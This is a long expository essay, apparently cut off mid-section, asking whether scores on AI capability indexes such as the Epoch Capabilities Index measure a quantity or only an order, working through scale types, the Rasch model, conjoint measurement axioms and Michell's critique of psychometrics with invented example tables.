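# Testing whether general capability in language models has quantitative structure

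## Order, quantity and what a capability score claims

General capability is how much a language model can do across many kinds of task when it attempts them. Research groups express it as a single number computed from the model's scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. If three models score 169, 171 and 174 on such an index, is the second gap in capability larger than the first, or do we know only the models' order?

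The model at 171 is invented, but the other two scores are real. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. The research organisation Epoch AI fits the index to benchmark results. The answer is easy as arithmetic, since three is more than two, but whether the arithmetic describes anything about the models depends on what sort of attribute capability is.

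Some widely reported claims depend on whether capability scores measure quantity or only order. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR warned that the scores may not reflect progress on broader, less defined work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. A confidence interval of this kind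 covers error in the scores and the trend line, but does not account for the possibility that one point near 170 represents a different amount of capability from one point near 140.

### Ordered attributes and quantities

An attribute is ordered if any two things can be compared by how much of it they have. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes state two requirements for this comparison. It must be connected, meaning that for any two objects, one has at least as much of the attribute as the other, with ties allowed. It must also be transitive, meaning that if a has at least as much as b, and b has at least as much as c, then a has at least as much as c. A pan balance orders objects by mass in this way, and a listener who judges which of two sounds is louder may order sounds by loudness.

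A quantity has this order and something more, and length is the usual illustration. Lay two rods side by side and one sees which is longer. Lay them end to end and they form a third rod. In 1887 the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz asked what must be true of such operations before numbers can stand for the results, and in 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder gave an improved set of conditions. In the modern version that Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, set out, they come to the following, put here in terms of rods:

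- Two rods joined end to end are longer than either alone. Since one can always join another, there is no greatest length.
- When one joins three or more rods, it makes no difference which pair one joins first.
- Joining respects the order: a longer rod in place of a shorter one never makes the whole shorter.
- If one rod is longer than another, some third rod is short enough to add to the shorter one without making up the difference. So there is no smallest length either.
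- Copies of any rod, however short, will outrun any other rod if one lays enough of them in a row. No length is infinitely greater than another.

When all of this holds, one can give every rod a positive number such that longer rods get larger numbers and a joined pair gets the sum of its parts. Any two ways of doing so differ only in the unit. (The cupboard of actual rods may well have a longest and a shortest member. The conditions concern the lengths there could be, and later versions of the theory allow for the fact that nobody can join rods without limit.)

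The last condition in the list also explains what an equal step is. Laying copies of one rod end to end and marking where each ends produces what measurement theorists call a standard sequence, which Luce and Suppes compare to the centimetre marks on a ruler. The gap between marks 3 and 4 equals the gap between marks 83 and 84 because each is one rod long. On this view, measurement finds a relation that existed before anyone wrote down a number. *History and Philosophy of Measurement* (Michell, 2004) defines measurement as estimating the ratio between a magnitude of a quantitative attribute and a unit.

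We cannot lay language models end to end like rods, but we can also state the conditions for quantity in terms of differences, as Hölder began to do. If three points lie in order on a line, the interval from the first to the second and the interval from the second to the third add up to the interval from the first to the third, just as the lengths of rods add up. If capability is a quantity, the steps from 169 to 171 and from 171 to 174 can likewise be compared and add up to the step from 169 to 174, and a step of the same size could occur elsewhere on the scale. Subtracting the scores does not establish this, because one can also subtract the numbers on football shirts. The quantity hypothesis is the empirical claim that capability has this structure, and it could be false.

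### What each scale permits

Luce and Suppes separate two problems. The first is whether numbers can represent an attribute at all. The second is how many different assignments of numbers would represent it equally well, which determines the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the types their usual names in 1946.

On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only order, so any change that keeps the order is permitted, such as squaring positive scores, taking their logarithms, or replacing them with ranks. An interval scale permits only multiplying every number by a positive constant and adding another constant, x → rx + s. This changes the unit and moves the zero but preserves the ratios of differences. Luce and Suppes's example is temperature as an ordinary thermometer shows it. A ratio scale has a true zero, so only the multiplication is permitted, x → rx. Their example is age,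 which can be counted in years or weeks by convention but always has its zero at birth.

Temperature shows the difference between the last two. A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the same temperatures are 293.15 and 283.15, a ratio of about 1.04. The difference between them is 10 on both scales.

The test in this example, that a claim should stay true under every change of numbers the scale permits, goes back to Stevens. Narens and Luce caution that theorists have not settled when it is an adequate criterion of meaning, but it is still a good way to find out what a statement assumes. For example, if something warms from 10 °C to 20 °C in one year and to 40 °C in the next, we might say that progress has doubled its pace. The table below gives those three readings in Celsius, in Fahrenheit, and after two other changes that keep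 their order.

| Scale | Start | One year | Two years | First rise | Second rise | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 | doubled |
| Fahrenheit | 50 | 68 | 104 | 18 | 36 | doubled |
| Logarithm (base 2) of Celsius | 3.32 | 4.32 | 5.32 | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| −100 divided by Celsius | −10 | −5 | −2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | halved |

All four rows put the readings in the same order. The doubling remains in Fahrenheit, which changes only the zero and the unit, but disappears in the lower two rows. We reject those two rows for temperature because physics gives us reasons to prefer Celsius and related scales. If capability is only ordered, we have no such reasons, and four equivalent rows of capability scores would describe the same history equally well.

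This problem arises in AI when the ECI is compared with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that when the index was launched, five points on it corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Suppose that relation held exactly, and that the best model began with a horizon of one hour and gained ten points in each of two years. Its horizon would rise to four hours, then to sixteen. Progress would be steady on the index, but the second year's gain in hours would be four times the first year's (twelve hours against three). Lewis (2026) makes the same point in *General capability*, describing the published charts of the two measures, one a shallow straight line and the other a steep upward curve, as essentially one picture with a transformed vertical axis.

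Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It treats the zero and the unit as arbitrary (it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 for convenience) and a change of slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. In effect, it claims that the index is an interval scale. Other statements about the index depend only on the order of the scores. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Squaring every score would not change these probabilities, and Fable 5.2 would still hold the record.

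### From a table of answers to a latent trait

The evidence for all such claims starts as a table in which each row is a model, each column is a test item, and each cell records how that model did on that item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter, calls this the response matrix and treats it as the common form of every AI evaluation. A cell may hold 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, or a fraction for partial credit or the share of repeated attempts that succeeded. The table for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has 48 models and 12,257 questions, while the one for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, has 134 rows and 500 tasks. Each SWE-bench Verified row usually describes a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and recover from errors. Capability indexes usually start from a coarser table, with whole benchmarks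 as columns and average scores in the cells.

The number of right answers in each row measures how many questions a model answered correctly, which need not be proportional to its ability. Lewis imagines two people who score 6 and 4 out of 10 on a maths test. The first answered 50% more questions correctly, but it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50% better at maths. It is much safer to infer that the first is probably better, since that requires only that score and ability tend to rise together. Gaps in the table cause a second difficulty. In the data for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time, only 88.8% of the cells are full, because evaluators ran the older models on 713 or 880 problems and the newer ones on all 1,055. A plain average would then compare models tested on different sets of problems.

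The usual remedy is to suppose a latent trait, an attribute that nobody observes directly and that analysts infer from the pattern of successes and failures. A statistical model then connects the trait to the cells. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker one number for ability, θ, and each item one number for difficulty, b. If P is the probability that the test-taker gets the item right, then

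ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − b, or equivalently P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The left-hand side of the first equation is the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. For a model with ability 2 and an item of difficulty 1, ability minus difficulty is 1, so the chance of success is P = 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half.

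Here are the model's predictions for two language models and two items.

| | Easy item (b = 0) | Hard item (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Model B (θ = 2) | 88% | 50% |

Model B is one unit of ability ahead of Model A. Its success rate is 15 percentage points higher on the easy item and 23 points higher on the hard one, but its odds of success are higher by the same factor on both, e, or about 2.72. This is exactly what a one-unit difference in ability means in the Rasch model, and it is much more definite than a percentage point on a benchmark.

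A good fit between the Rasch model and a table of results does not show that ability comes in equal units. If we replace every ability θ with e^θ and every difficulty b with e^b, the formula becomes P = e^θ / (e^θ + e^b), and every predicted probability stays the same. But abilities of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so two equal steps become steps of 4.7 and 12.7. No table of results could support one version over the other. The spacing of the abilities comes partly from a decision to write the model as a difference, with a particular curve to turn differences into probabilities. Lewis's main complaint about the ECI's intervals is that they come from an assumed curve of this kind. A table can, however, contradict the claim common to both versions, that moving from A to B multiplies the odds by the same factor on every item. If an attribute had only order, we would have no reason to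 expect the factor to be the same.

### Three possible answers

General capability may not put models in a single order. Models might only be better or worse at particular things, and there would be no answer to which is more capable overall until someone decided how much each thing counts. An index would not reveal this problem by itself, because a weighted average ranks any set of models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example of a ranking that reverses. Before Fable 5.2 appeared, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering benchmarks. (Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, and Astra's general score later stood at 169.) Gaps of two or three points may be noise, and one reversal between neighbours is weak evidence. If reversals were common and large, the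 question about 169, 171 and 174 would wrongly assume that general capability puts models in a single order.

Capability may instead have only an order. Lewis compares it to skill at football. Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but there is no natural scale for comparing the two gaps. If capability is like this, rankings and records would still be meaningful, and so would a statement that one model is no more capable than another. METR's factor of 1.9 would still be a fact about an index, but it would not describe anything in capability itself. More data could make the scores more precise but would not resolve this doubt.

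If capability is a quantity, the steps between the three models have sizes and the opening question has an answer, though it may not be the one the index gives. Temperature is a quantity, but a thermometer with evenly spaced marks will misreport it if the tube widens towards the top, and an index could distort capability in the same way. The claim that ten points are worth the same at 100 as at 140 therefore assumes both that capability is a quantity and that equal differences in ECI score correspond to equal differences in capability. Different abilities may also have different structures. Skill at arithmetic could be a quantity even if general capability, which covers arithmetic, law, programming and everything else on the benchmarks, is only an order or not even that.

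## The theory: how conjoint measurement finds quantity in order alone

Nobody can join abilities end to end the way they join rods. Two students who each solve half of an exam do not combine into one student who solves all of it. The physicist Norman Campbell thought this ruled out measurement in psychology. As Luce and Suppes reconstruct his argument, measurement needs a quantitative structure that experiments could confirm or refute, the only known source of such a structure is an operation that joins things, and psychology has no such operation of its own.

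Conjoint measurement is a reply to the claim that an attribute can be shown to be quantitative only by joining objects together. The economist Gérard Debreu published one version in 1960, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently published another in 1964. Debreu wanted to show economists how indifference curves, which mark the combinations of goods that a buyer likes equally well, could yield a utility scale on which differences can be compared. His proof relied on topology, while Luce and Tukey needed only algebra, and their version includes his as a special case.

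Both versions start from an attribute that depends on two factors. For example, the appeal of a reward depends on its size and how long the wait is, and a test score depends on who takes the test and how hard the items are. If the two factors combine in the right way, the order of their joint effects is enough to show that both factors are quantities, even if nobody has measured either one before.

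### Trading ability against difficulty

Here are some invented scores, in percent correct, for three models on three classes of item.

| | Hard (x) | Medium (y) | Easy (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Model B | 25 | 40 | 60 |
| Model C | 45 | 65 | 80 |

Even if we trust only the order of these nine numbers and not their sizes, we can still compare a step in ability with a step in difficulty. Model A scores 20 on medium items. Switching to easy items raises the score to 50, while switching to Model B raises it only to 40, so the step from medium to easy is larger than the step from A to B. Model B scores 40 on medium items. Switching to easy items raises the score to 60, while switching to Model C raises it to 65, so the step from medium to easy is smaller than the step from B to C. The step from A to B is therefore smaller than the step from B to C.

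The scores 169, 171 and 174 left in doubt whether the second improvement was larger than the first. We concluded that it was by measuring both improvements against the same gap in difficulty. This assumes that the gap is the same size for both pairs of models, which is false in this table. The axioms of conjoint measurement are the conditions under which the assumption holds.

### The axioms

(A, x) denotes the result of Model A on item class x, ≽ means "is at least as high as", and ~ means a tie. Luce and Tukey used four axioms, which Johnston restates in *The Conjoint Measurement Problem* (1966). Independence follows from these four, but later accounts usually list it separately because it is the natural thing to check first.

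The first axiom, *weak order*, requires the relation ≽ to be connected and transitive over all the cells of the table, including cells in different rows and columns. Percentages meet this condition automatically, but other data may not. In Johnston's example, each voter ranks some candidates. We know which candidate each voter prefers, but not whether one voter likes her favourite more than another voter likes his. Similarly, a table with a chess rating in one column and a percentage in the next has an order within each column but none across them.

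*Independence*, also called single cancellation, requires that the order of the models be the same on every class of item, and the order of the item classes the same for every model:

(A, x) ≽ (B, x) if and only if (A, y) ≽ (B, y)

(A, x) ≽ (A, y) if and only if (B, x) ≽ (B, y)

On a graph with item classes along the bottom and one line for each model, independence means that the lines never cross. The table above satisfies independence because every row rises from left to right and every column rises from top to bottom. When independence holds, we can call one model better or one class harder without adding "on these items" or "for this model". But an attribute that is ordered but not quantitative could also satisfy independence.

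*Double cancellation* is where quantity comes in. For any three models and any three item classes,

if (B, x) ≽ (A, y) and (C, y) ≽ (B, z), then (C, x) ≽ (A, z).

To see why an additive attribute must obey this rule, suppose that each model has a value f, each item class has a value g, and the sums of the two put the cells in their observed order. The table then gives two inequalities:

f(B) + g(x) > f(A) + g(y), because 25 is more than 20

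f(C) + g(y) > f(B) + g(z), because 65 is more than 60

Add them, and f(B) and g(y) appear on both sides. Cancelling these two terms, which give the axiom its name, leaves

f(C) + g(x) > f(A) + g(z).

Model C should therefore score higher on hard items than Model A does on easy ones. But C scores 45 and A scores 50, so no values for the models and item classes can reproduce the order of this table.

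The move from A to B outweighs the move from hard to medium, and the move from B to C outweighs the move from medium to easy. Yet the whole move from hard to easy outweighs the whole move from A to C. This cannot happen with lengths, because if each of two planks is longer than its partner, the two planks laid end to end are longer than the two partners laid end to end.

If Model C scored 55 on hard items instead of 45, the contradiction would disappear, because 55 is more than 50. We can then give the models the values 0, 3 and 8 and the item classes the values 0, 2 and 6. The sums are as follows, with the percentages in brackets.

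| | Hard (0) | Medium (2) | Easy (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0) | 0 (10%) | 2 (20%) | 6 (50%) |
| Model B (3) | 3 (25%) | 5 (40%) | 9 (60%) |
| Model C (8) | 8 (55%) | 10 (65%) | 14 (80%) |

From lowest to highest, the sums are 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 14 and the percentages are 10, 20, 25, 40, 50, 55, 60, 65, 80. Both put the cells in the same order. B's lead over A is 15 percentage points on hard items, 20 on medium ones and 10 on easy ones, but on the new scale it is 3 at every difficulty. The new scale stretches the percentages unevenly, without changing their order, so that the three lines on the graph are parallel.

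Statisticians would call the uneven lead an interaction between model and item class. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) frame the question as whether rescaling the results, while keeping their order, can remove the interaction. The Rasch model fixes the rescaling in advance, as the log-odds of success. Conjoint measurement is a test of whether any order-preserving rescaling can remove the interaction. Luce and Suppes point out that if independence were enough, rescaling could make any set of non-crossing lines parallel, but the first table is a counterexample.

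The other two axioms are about how many levels each factor has and how far they extend. *Solvability* requires that a change in one factor can always be matched by a change in the other. Given a model A and two item classes x and y, there must be a model D with (D, x) ~ (A, y), and given two models A and B and a class x, there must be a class y with (B, y) ~ (A, x). This strong form is awkward because each match requires another one further out, so the levels never end. Narens and Luce describe a milder version, restricted solvability, which requires a match only when one level overshoots the target and another falls short. They give the example of loudness, where the limits of human hearing mean that changing the frequency of a tone of fixed intensity cannot always make it as loud as a given tone. But if one frequency makes it too loud and another too soft, it is reasonable to expect that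 some frequency between them will make the two tones equally loud.

The *Archimedean condition*, which we earlier applied to rods, here requires that enough equal steps, however small, take us from one model past any better one.

### The theorem and the equal steps

From these axioms Luce and Tukey proved that there are functions f on the models and g on the item classes such that, for all models A and B and all classes x and y,

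(A, x) ≽ (B, y) if and only if f(A) + g(x) ≥ f(B) + g(y).

They also proved how much freedom is left in the numbers. If f′ and g′ are another pair that works, then

f′ = r·f + s and g′ = r·g + t,

where r is positive and s and t may be any numbers. We may choose the unit and the two zeros, and nothing else. Both scales are interval scales, and because r is the same for both they have a common unit, so it makes sense to say that the step from one model to another equals the step from one class of item to another. The percentages contributed only their order to all this.

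The proof depends on a procedure that we could in principle carry out to build equal steps. Suppose we have two classes of item, hard and easy, and a weak model that scores 12% on the hard items and 27% on the easy ones. We look for a second model that scores 27% on the hard items. Its improvement over the first exactly makes up for the extra difficulty, so the step between the two models is worth one hard-to-easy gap. If the second model scores 50% on the easy items, we look for a third that scores 50% on the hard ones. If the third scores 73% on the easy items, we look for a fourth that scores 73% on the hard ones, and so on. The result is a standard sequence, in which every step in ability is worth the same gap in difficulty. The four models' scores on the hard items rise by 15, 23 and 23 points, but the steps in ability are equal by construction.

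A different ruler could have been built from the gap between medium and easy items. Double cancellation, together with the other axioms, guarantees that the same steps are equal on any two such rulers. Johnston describes the corresponding check for loudness. A listener has one dial for frequency and one for intensity. The experimenter marks each dial at one unit, two units, three units and so on, so that settings with the same number of units match in loudness across the dials. If the two contributions add, then two units of intensity with none of frequency, one unit of each, and two units of frequency with none of intensity must all sound equally loud, and likewise for every larger total. Narens and Luce report that Levelt, Riemersma and Bunt in 1972 and Falmagne in 1976 carried out such constructions for loudness.

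Standard sequences also supply the operation that Campbell thought psychology lacked. The mathematical psychologists David Krantz and Eric Holman showed how to define it, and Narens and Luce explain Holman's method. The method starts with a fixed model O and a fixed item class x. To add the step from O to B to the step from O to A, one first finds the item class y that makes up for the step to B, so that (O, y) ~ (B, x). One then finds the model D for which (D, x) ~ (A, y). D lies as far above A as B lies above O, because the same change from x to y makes up for both steps. If the Thomsen condition holds, which is double cancellation for ties, and only then, it makes no difference which pair of steps one adds first, just as it makes no difference which pair of rods one joins first. Hölder's older theory of lengths then applies. Campbell was right that measurement of this kind rests on an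 additive operation but wrong that anyone had to perform it physically.

### What a pass is worth

A small table can easily pass a test of additivity by chance. *Which Young Tableaux Can Represent an Outer Sum?* (Mallows and Vanderbei, 2015) treats the problem as pure mathematics. If all nine cells of a three-by-three table differ, and every row and column rises, there are 42 possible rank orders. Additive values exist for 36 of them, and the other 6 violate double cancellation. A table drawn at random from the 42 would therefore pass six times in seven.

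Independence is much harder to satisfy by chance. Nine different numbers can fill a three-by-three table in 362,880 ways, and only 1,512 of these, or one in 240, keep the same order of rows in every column and the same order of columns in every row. But models whose abilities could be ranked but had no quantitative structure would also satisfy independence. A three-by-three table that satisfies both conditions can therefore be good evidence of order while adding little evidence of quantity.

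A table with only two rows or two columns can test independence but nothing further. Mallows and Vanderbei proved that every two-row table that rises along its rows and columns has an additive scale, however many columns it has. A comparison of two models on a hundred benchmarks could reveal a reversal, which would violate independence, but without one it cannot provide evidence against quantitative structure. The same is true of a hundred models on two benchmarks.

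Larger tables are more demanding. The table below gives Mallows and Vanderbei's counts for the sizes that they worked through by computer.

| Size of table | Rising orders | Additive | Break double cancellation | Pass it but are not additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 42 | 36 (86%) | 6 | 0 |
| 3 × 4 | 462 | 295 (64%) | 159 | 8 |
| 3 × 5 | 6,006 | 2,583 (43%) | 3,233 | 190 |
| 3 × 6 | 87,516 | 23,580 (27%) | 60,784 | 3,152 |
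| 4 × 4 | 24,024 | 6,660 (28%) | 16,432 | 932 |

Araujo, Black and colleagues (2023) proved in *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux* that this trend continues, with the additive share of the rising orders tending to zero as a table with at least three rows and three columns grows. A large table that passed every condition would therefore be strong evidence of additive structure. The percentages are only a rough guide to how severe each test is, because they are calculated as if all rising orders were equally likely, which no theory of merely ordered ability predicts. Real scores also contain sampling error (a cell at 45 might belong at 55), so checking the conditions requires statistical tests.

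### Why finite tables need more conditions

The last column of counts may seem to contradict the theorem, where double cancellation was the only condition of its kind. Here is one of the eight three-by-four orders that pass double cancellation but have no additive scale. The percentages are invented to fit the order.

| | Class 1 (hardest) | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 (easiest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
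| Model A | 5 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 15 | 30 | 55 | 70 |
| Model C | 20 | 45 | 80 | 90 |

Leave out any one column and the rest has additive values. With all four columns in place, four comparisons go round in a circle:

- C scores 20 on class 1 and B scores 30 on class 2, so the step from B to C is smaller than the gap between classes 1 and 2.
- A scores 10 on class 2 and B scores 15 on class 1, so that gap is smaller than the step from A to B.
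- B scores 55 on class 3 and A scores 60 on class 4, so the step from A to B is smaller than the gap between classes 3 and 4.
- B scores 70 on class 4 and C scores 80 on class 3, so that gap is smaller than the step from B to C.

The step from B to C would have to be smaller than itself. Double cancellation does not detect this contradiction because it involves only three columns at a time, and the circle takes four columns to form.

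In the theorem, the solvability axiom covers such cases. If every match it requires existed, the table would have many more rows and columns, and a conflict like this one would appear somewhere among them as an ordinary violation of double cancellation. A finite table lacks those extra rows and columns, so one has to check for longer conflicts directly. Narens (1974), in *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, notes that theorists prove representation theorems for finite structures with different techniques, which the logician Dana Scott developed in the 1960s.

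All the further conditions follow one pattern, which Araujo and colleagues state in general form. It involves two separate sets of cells, where each row and each column supplies as many cells to the first set as to the second. On any additive scale the two sets have the same total, because they contain the same row and column values. But if every cell in the first set can be paired with a higher cell in the second, the first total would have to be lower, so no additive scale exists. Double cancellation is the case with three pairs, and the circle above has four. Araujo and colleagues conjecture that every failure of additivity contains such a pairing.

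Listing the patterns in advance is hard. After the three-by-five tables, Mallows and Vanderbei hoped that they had a complete list, but the three-by-six tables required eight new patterns. Any particular table can be tested without the list. They did this with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution to a set of linear inequalities. The computer looks for row and column values between 0 and 1 that put the cells in the observed order and make the smallest gap between consecutive cells in that order as large as possible. An additive scale exists if and only if that gap is above zero.

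No such calculation can settle solvability or the Archimedean condition. Solvability is a claim about what exists, so a table in which no model ties with a given cell does not refute it, because the match might be a model that nobody has trained yet. Finding one match does not show that all the others exist either. An endless series of equal steps that never reached some better model would violate the Archimedean condition, but any real table has a finite number of rows. Both conditions are therefore assumptions about the whole range of possible models and items. The longer cancellation conditions provide some indirect evidence about them, since a table that broke one would show that the axioms cannot all be true together.

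The uniqueness result also weakens in a finite table. For the corrected three-by-three table I gave the models the values 0, 3 and 8, which makes the second step between models 1.67 times the first. Values of 0, 30 and 62 for the models and 0, 20 and 51 for the items reproduce the same order, but make the second step 1.07 times the first. So do values of 0, 3 and 102 for the models and 0, 2 and 100 for the items, which make it 33 times the first. The order establishes only that the second step is larger. More models and items would narrow the range, and exact ties would narrow it most, because a tie gives an equation while other comparisons give only an inequality. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when a finite set of comparisons determines the scale completely, apart from unit and zero. A claim that progress was 1.9 times as fast in one period as in another would require a much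 richer table than this one.

### Other ways for factors to combine

A table that fails counts against only the hypothesis that these two factors add on some scale. Capability could still be a quantity that combines with difficulty in another way. Narens and Luce describe conjoint structures that violate the Thomsen condition but still have numerical scales, based on operations other than addition. A third factor, such as the time allowed for each item, might also be affecting the results.

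Polynomial conjoint measurement, which Krantz and the psychologist Amos Tversky developed in the 1960s, extends the theory to rules that mix sums and products. Tversky (1967) sets out the problem for a three-dimensional table, for example bundles of bread, wine and beer ordered by the most a consumer would pay for them. With three factors, the rule might be a plain sum, a plain product, or a mixture such as (f + g) × h. These kinds of rule have different cancellation conditions, so the order of the results can help to tell them apart. Luce and Suppes note that with three or more factors, a suitably strengthened form of independence implies the Thomsen condition, so establishing a plain sum no longer requires that condition as a separate axiom.

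### Sums or products

Even a table that passed every test would leave one choice open. Suppose f and g are additive values, and define F = e^f and G = e^g. Because exponentials turn sums into products and preserve order,

f(A) + g(x) ≥ f(B) + g(y) if and only if F(A) × G(x) ≥ F(B) × G(y).

The multiplicative scale fits the data exactly as well as the additive one. In the corrected table, raising 2 to the power of each value changes the models' values from 0, 3 and 8 to 1, 8 and 256, and the items' values from 0, 2 and 6 to 1, 4 and 64. Multiplying the new values puts all nine cells in the same order as adding the old ones. The two forms of the Rasch model, one with θ and the other with e^θ, are related in the same way.

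Luce (1965) uses kinetic energy as an example. Physicists write it as a product, ½mv², but taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of contributions from mass and speed. Both forms put pairs of mass and speed in the same order, so someone who knew only that order could not tell whether the contributions multiply or add.

Physicists can use facts other than order to choose a scale. An object's mass, for example, depends on its volume and on the substance it is made of. Narens and Luce explain that the order of masses alone would allow us to replace volume with its square or cube, provided we did the same to density. But volumes can also be combined by pouring liquids together, and physicists choose the power that makes the conjoint scale of volume agree with the scale that comes from pouring. Nobody knows of a similar operation for language models that would favour one form of the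 capability scale over the other.

Scientists may choose a scale for convenience even when another scale would let them add the quantities. In special relativity, velocities along a line do not simply add; u and v combine as (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light. A change of scale would make them add, but Narens and Luce explain that physicists keep the usual scale because they want velocity to remain distance divided by time.

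The choice of scale affects how one describes progress. Suppose four models, released a year apart, have the additive values 0, 3, 6 and 9. Capability has grown linearly, by 3 a year. On the multiplicative scale, again with powers of 2, the same models have the values 1, 8, 64 and 512, and capability has grown exponentially, eightfold a year. The eightfold rate is arbitrary too, because squaring all the multiplicative values gives an equally good scale on which capability grows 64-fold a year. A slowdown on the additive scale can also be a speed-up on the multiplicative one. Additive values of 0, 3 and 5 rise by 3 and then by 2, while the corresponding multiplicative values, 1, 8 and 32, rise by 7 and then by 24.

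The two descriptions agree on how the steps compare in difficulty. In the last example, the first improvement makes up for a larger increase in item difficulty than the second does, whether we express an improvement as a difference or as a ratio. If capability satisfied the axioms, "this year's step was larger than last year's" and "this year's step was worth two of last year's" would both have a definite meaning in terms of the increase in difficulty each step makes up for. Whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially would still depend on which form of the scale we chose.

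## The argument that psychology assumed quantity without testing it

Luce and Tukey's 1964 theory gave psychologists a way to test whether an ability is a quantity, but few of those who built mental tests used it. Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has argued since the 1990s that this neglect undermines their claim to measure anything. He criticizes psychometrics, the branch of psychology that constructs tests and statistical models of test scores. The Rasch model comes from psychometrics, and capability indexes use models of the same family.

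Michell (1997) divides the work of making a science quantitative into two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether the attribute is a quantity. The instrumental task is to construct procedures that estimate how much of it each person or thing has. His argument runs as follows:

1. Some attributes are quantities and others are not, so only evidence can settle whether a particular attribute is one.
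2. To measure an attribute is to estimate how many units of it something has, so anyone who claims to measure an attribute is committed to its being a quantity.
3. Psychometricians claim to measure intellectual abilities, personality traits and social attitudes.
4. They have never seriously tested whether these attributes are quantities.

Therefore their claims to measure depend on a hypothesis that they have no scientific reason to accept.

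In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, Michell (2000) argues that nobody yet knows whether abilities are quantities, like length, or have a non-quantitative structure, like kinship and grammar. He also describes a possible test, in which three people, A, B and C, in rising order of ability, work at three levels of motivation. Suppose that A at level 2 does as well as B at level 1, and B at level 3 does as well as C at level 2. If ability and motivation are quantities that add, A at level 3 should do exactly as well as C at level 1. This prediction, which could fail, is the Thomsen condition again.

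### Why Michell calls the omission pathological

Michell accepts that scientists often believe hypotheses they have not tested, which they may have adopted provisionally or not yet know how to test. He calls this failure to test pathological when a discipline accepts a hypothesis without a serious test and also ignores or disguises having done so, because nobody then looks for the error. He compares psychometricians to someone solving a crossword who writes "quantitative" in the first twelve-letter space and pastes a new clue over the old one so that the answer fits.

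Before 1964, psychologists could say that nobody knew how to test whether attributes like ability are quantitative. Conjoint measurement then provided a method, but textbooks and university courses left it out. Even a 1982 review meant to relate the measurement of intelligence to developments in measurement theory did not mention it. Michell takes these omissions as evidence that psychologists were ignoring the problem, not just postponing it. A review of Michell's book on the history of the subject, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, agrees that measurement theory had turned a metaphysical problem into a scientific one and that psychologists conspicuously failed to take it up.

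In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee, including Norman Campbell, to consider whether the intensity of sensations could be measured. Its final report, in 1940, criticised Stevens's scale of loudness. In 1946 Stevens defined measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Under this definition, anyone with a rule for scoring a test is already measuring, so there is no need to investigate whether the attribute being tested is quantitative.

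Stevens's scale types could have reopened the question of whether psychological attributes are quantitative, since an interval scale requires quantitative differences. But Michell (2008) argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* that psychometricians concluded that test scores must form an interval scale because they routinely applied linear transformations to them, when they should have asked which transformations the structure of the attribute allowed.

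Michell attributes this to two interests. Measurement gave a young discipline the standing of a science, and after the Second World War it helped psychologists compete for research grants. These motives might explain why psychologists did not test whether psychological attributes are quantitative, but they are not evidence about whether the attributes are. One can also accept the four premises and regard the omission as ordinary carelessness. Michell would exempt from this criticism any group of psychometricians who said openly that they were assuming quantity and that someone would eventually have to check.

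### What right and wrong answers can show

Michell argues that numerical test scores don't show that whatever lies behind them is a quantity, though they may make that seem natural, because the scores summarize something less orderly, the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here are three invented patterns.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1 |
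| Model B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 2 |
| Model C | right | wrong | right | right | 3 |

Model B solved everything that Model A solved and one item more, so we can say that B did better without counting items. Model C also did better than A. But C missed an item that B solved, so C is ahead of B only if we decide that the items count equally. Mathematicians call an ordering like this, where some pairs can't be compared, a partial order.

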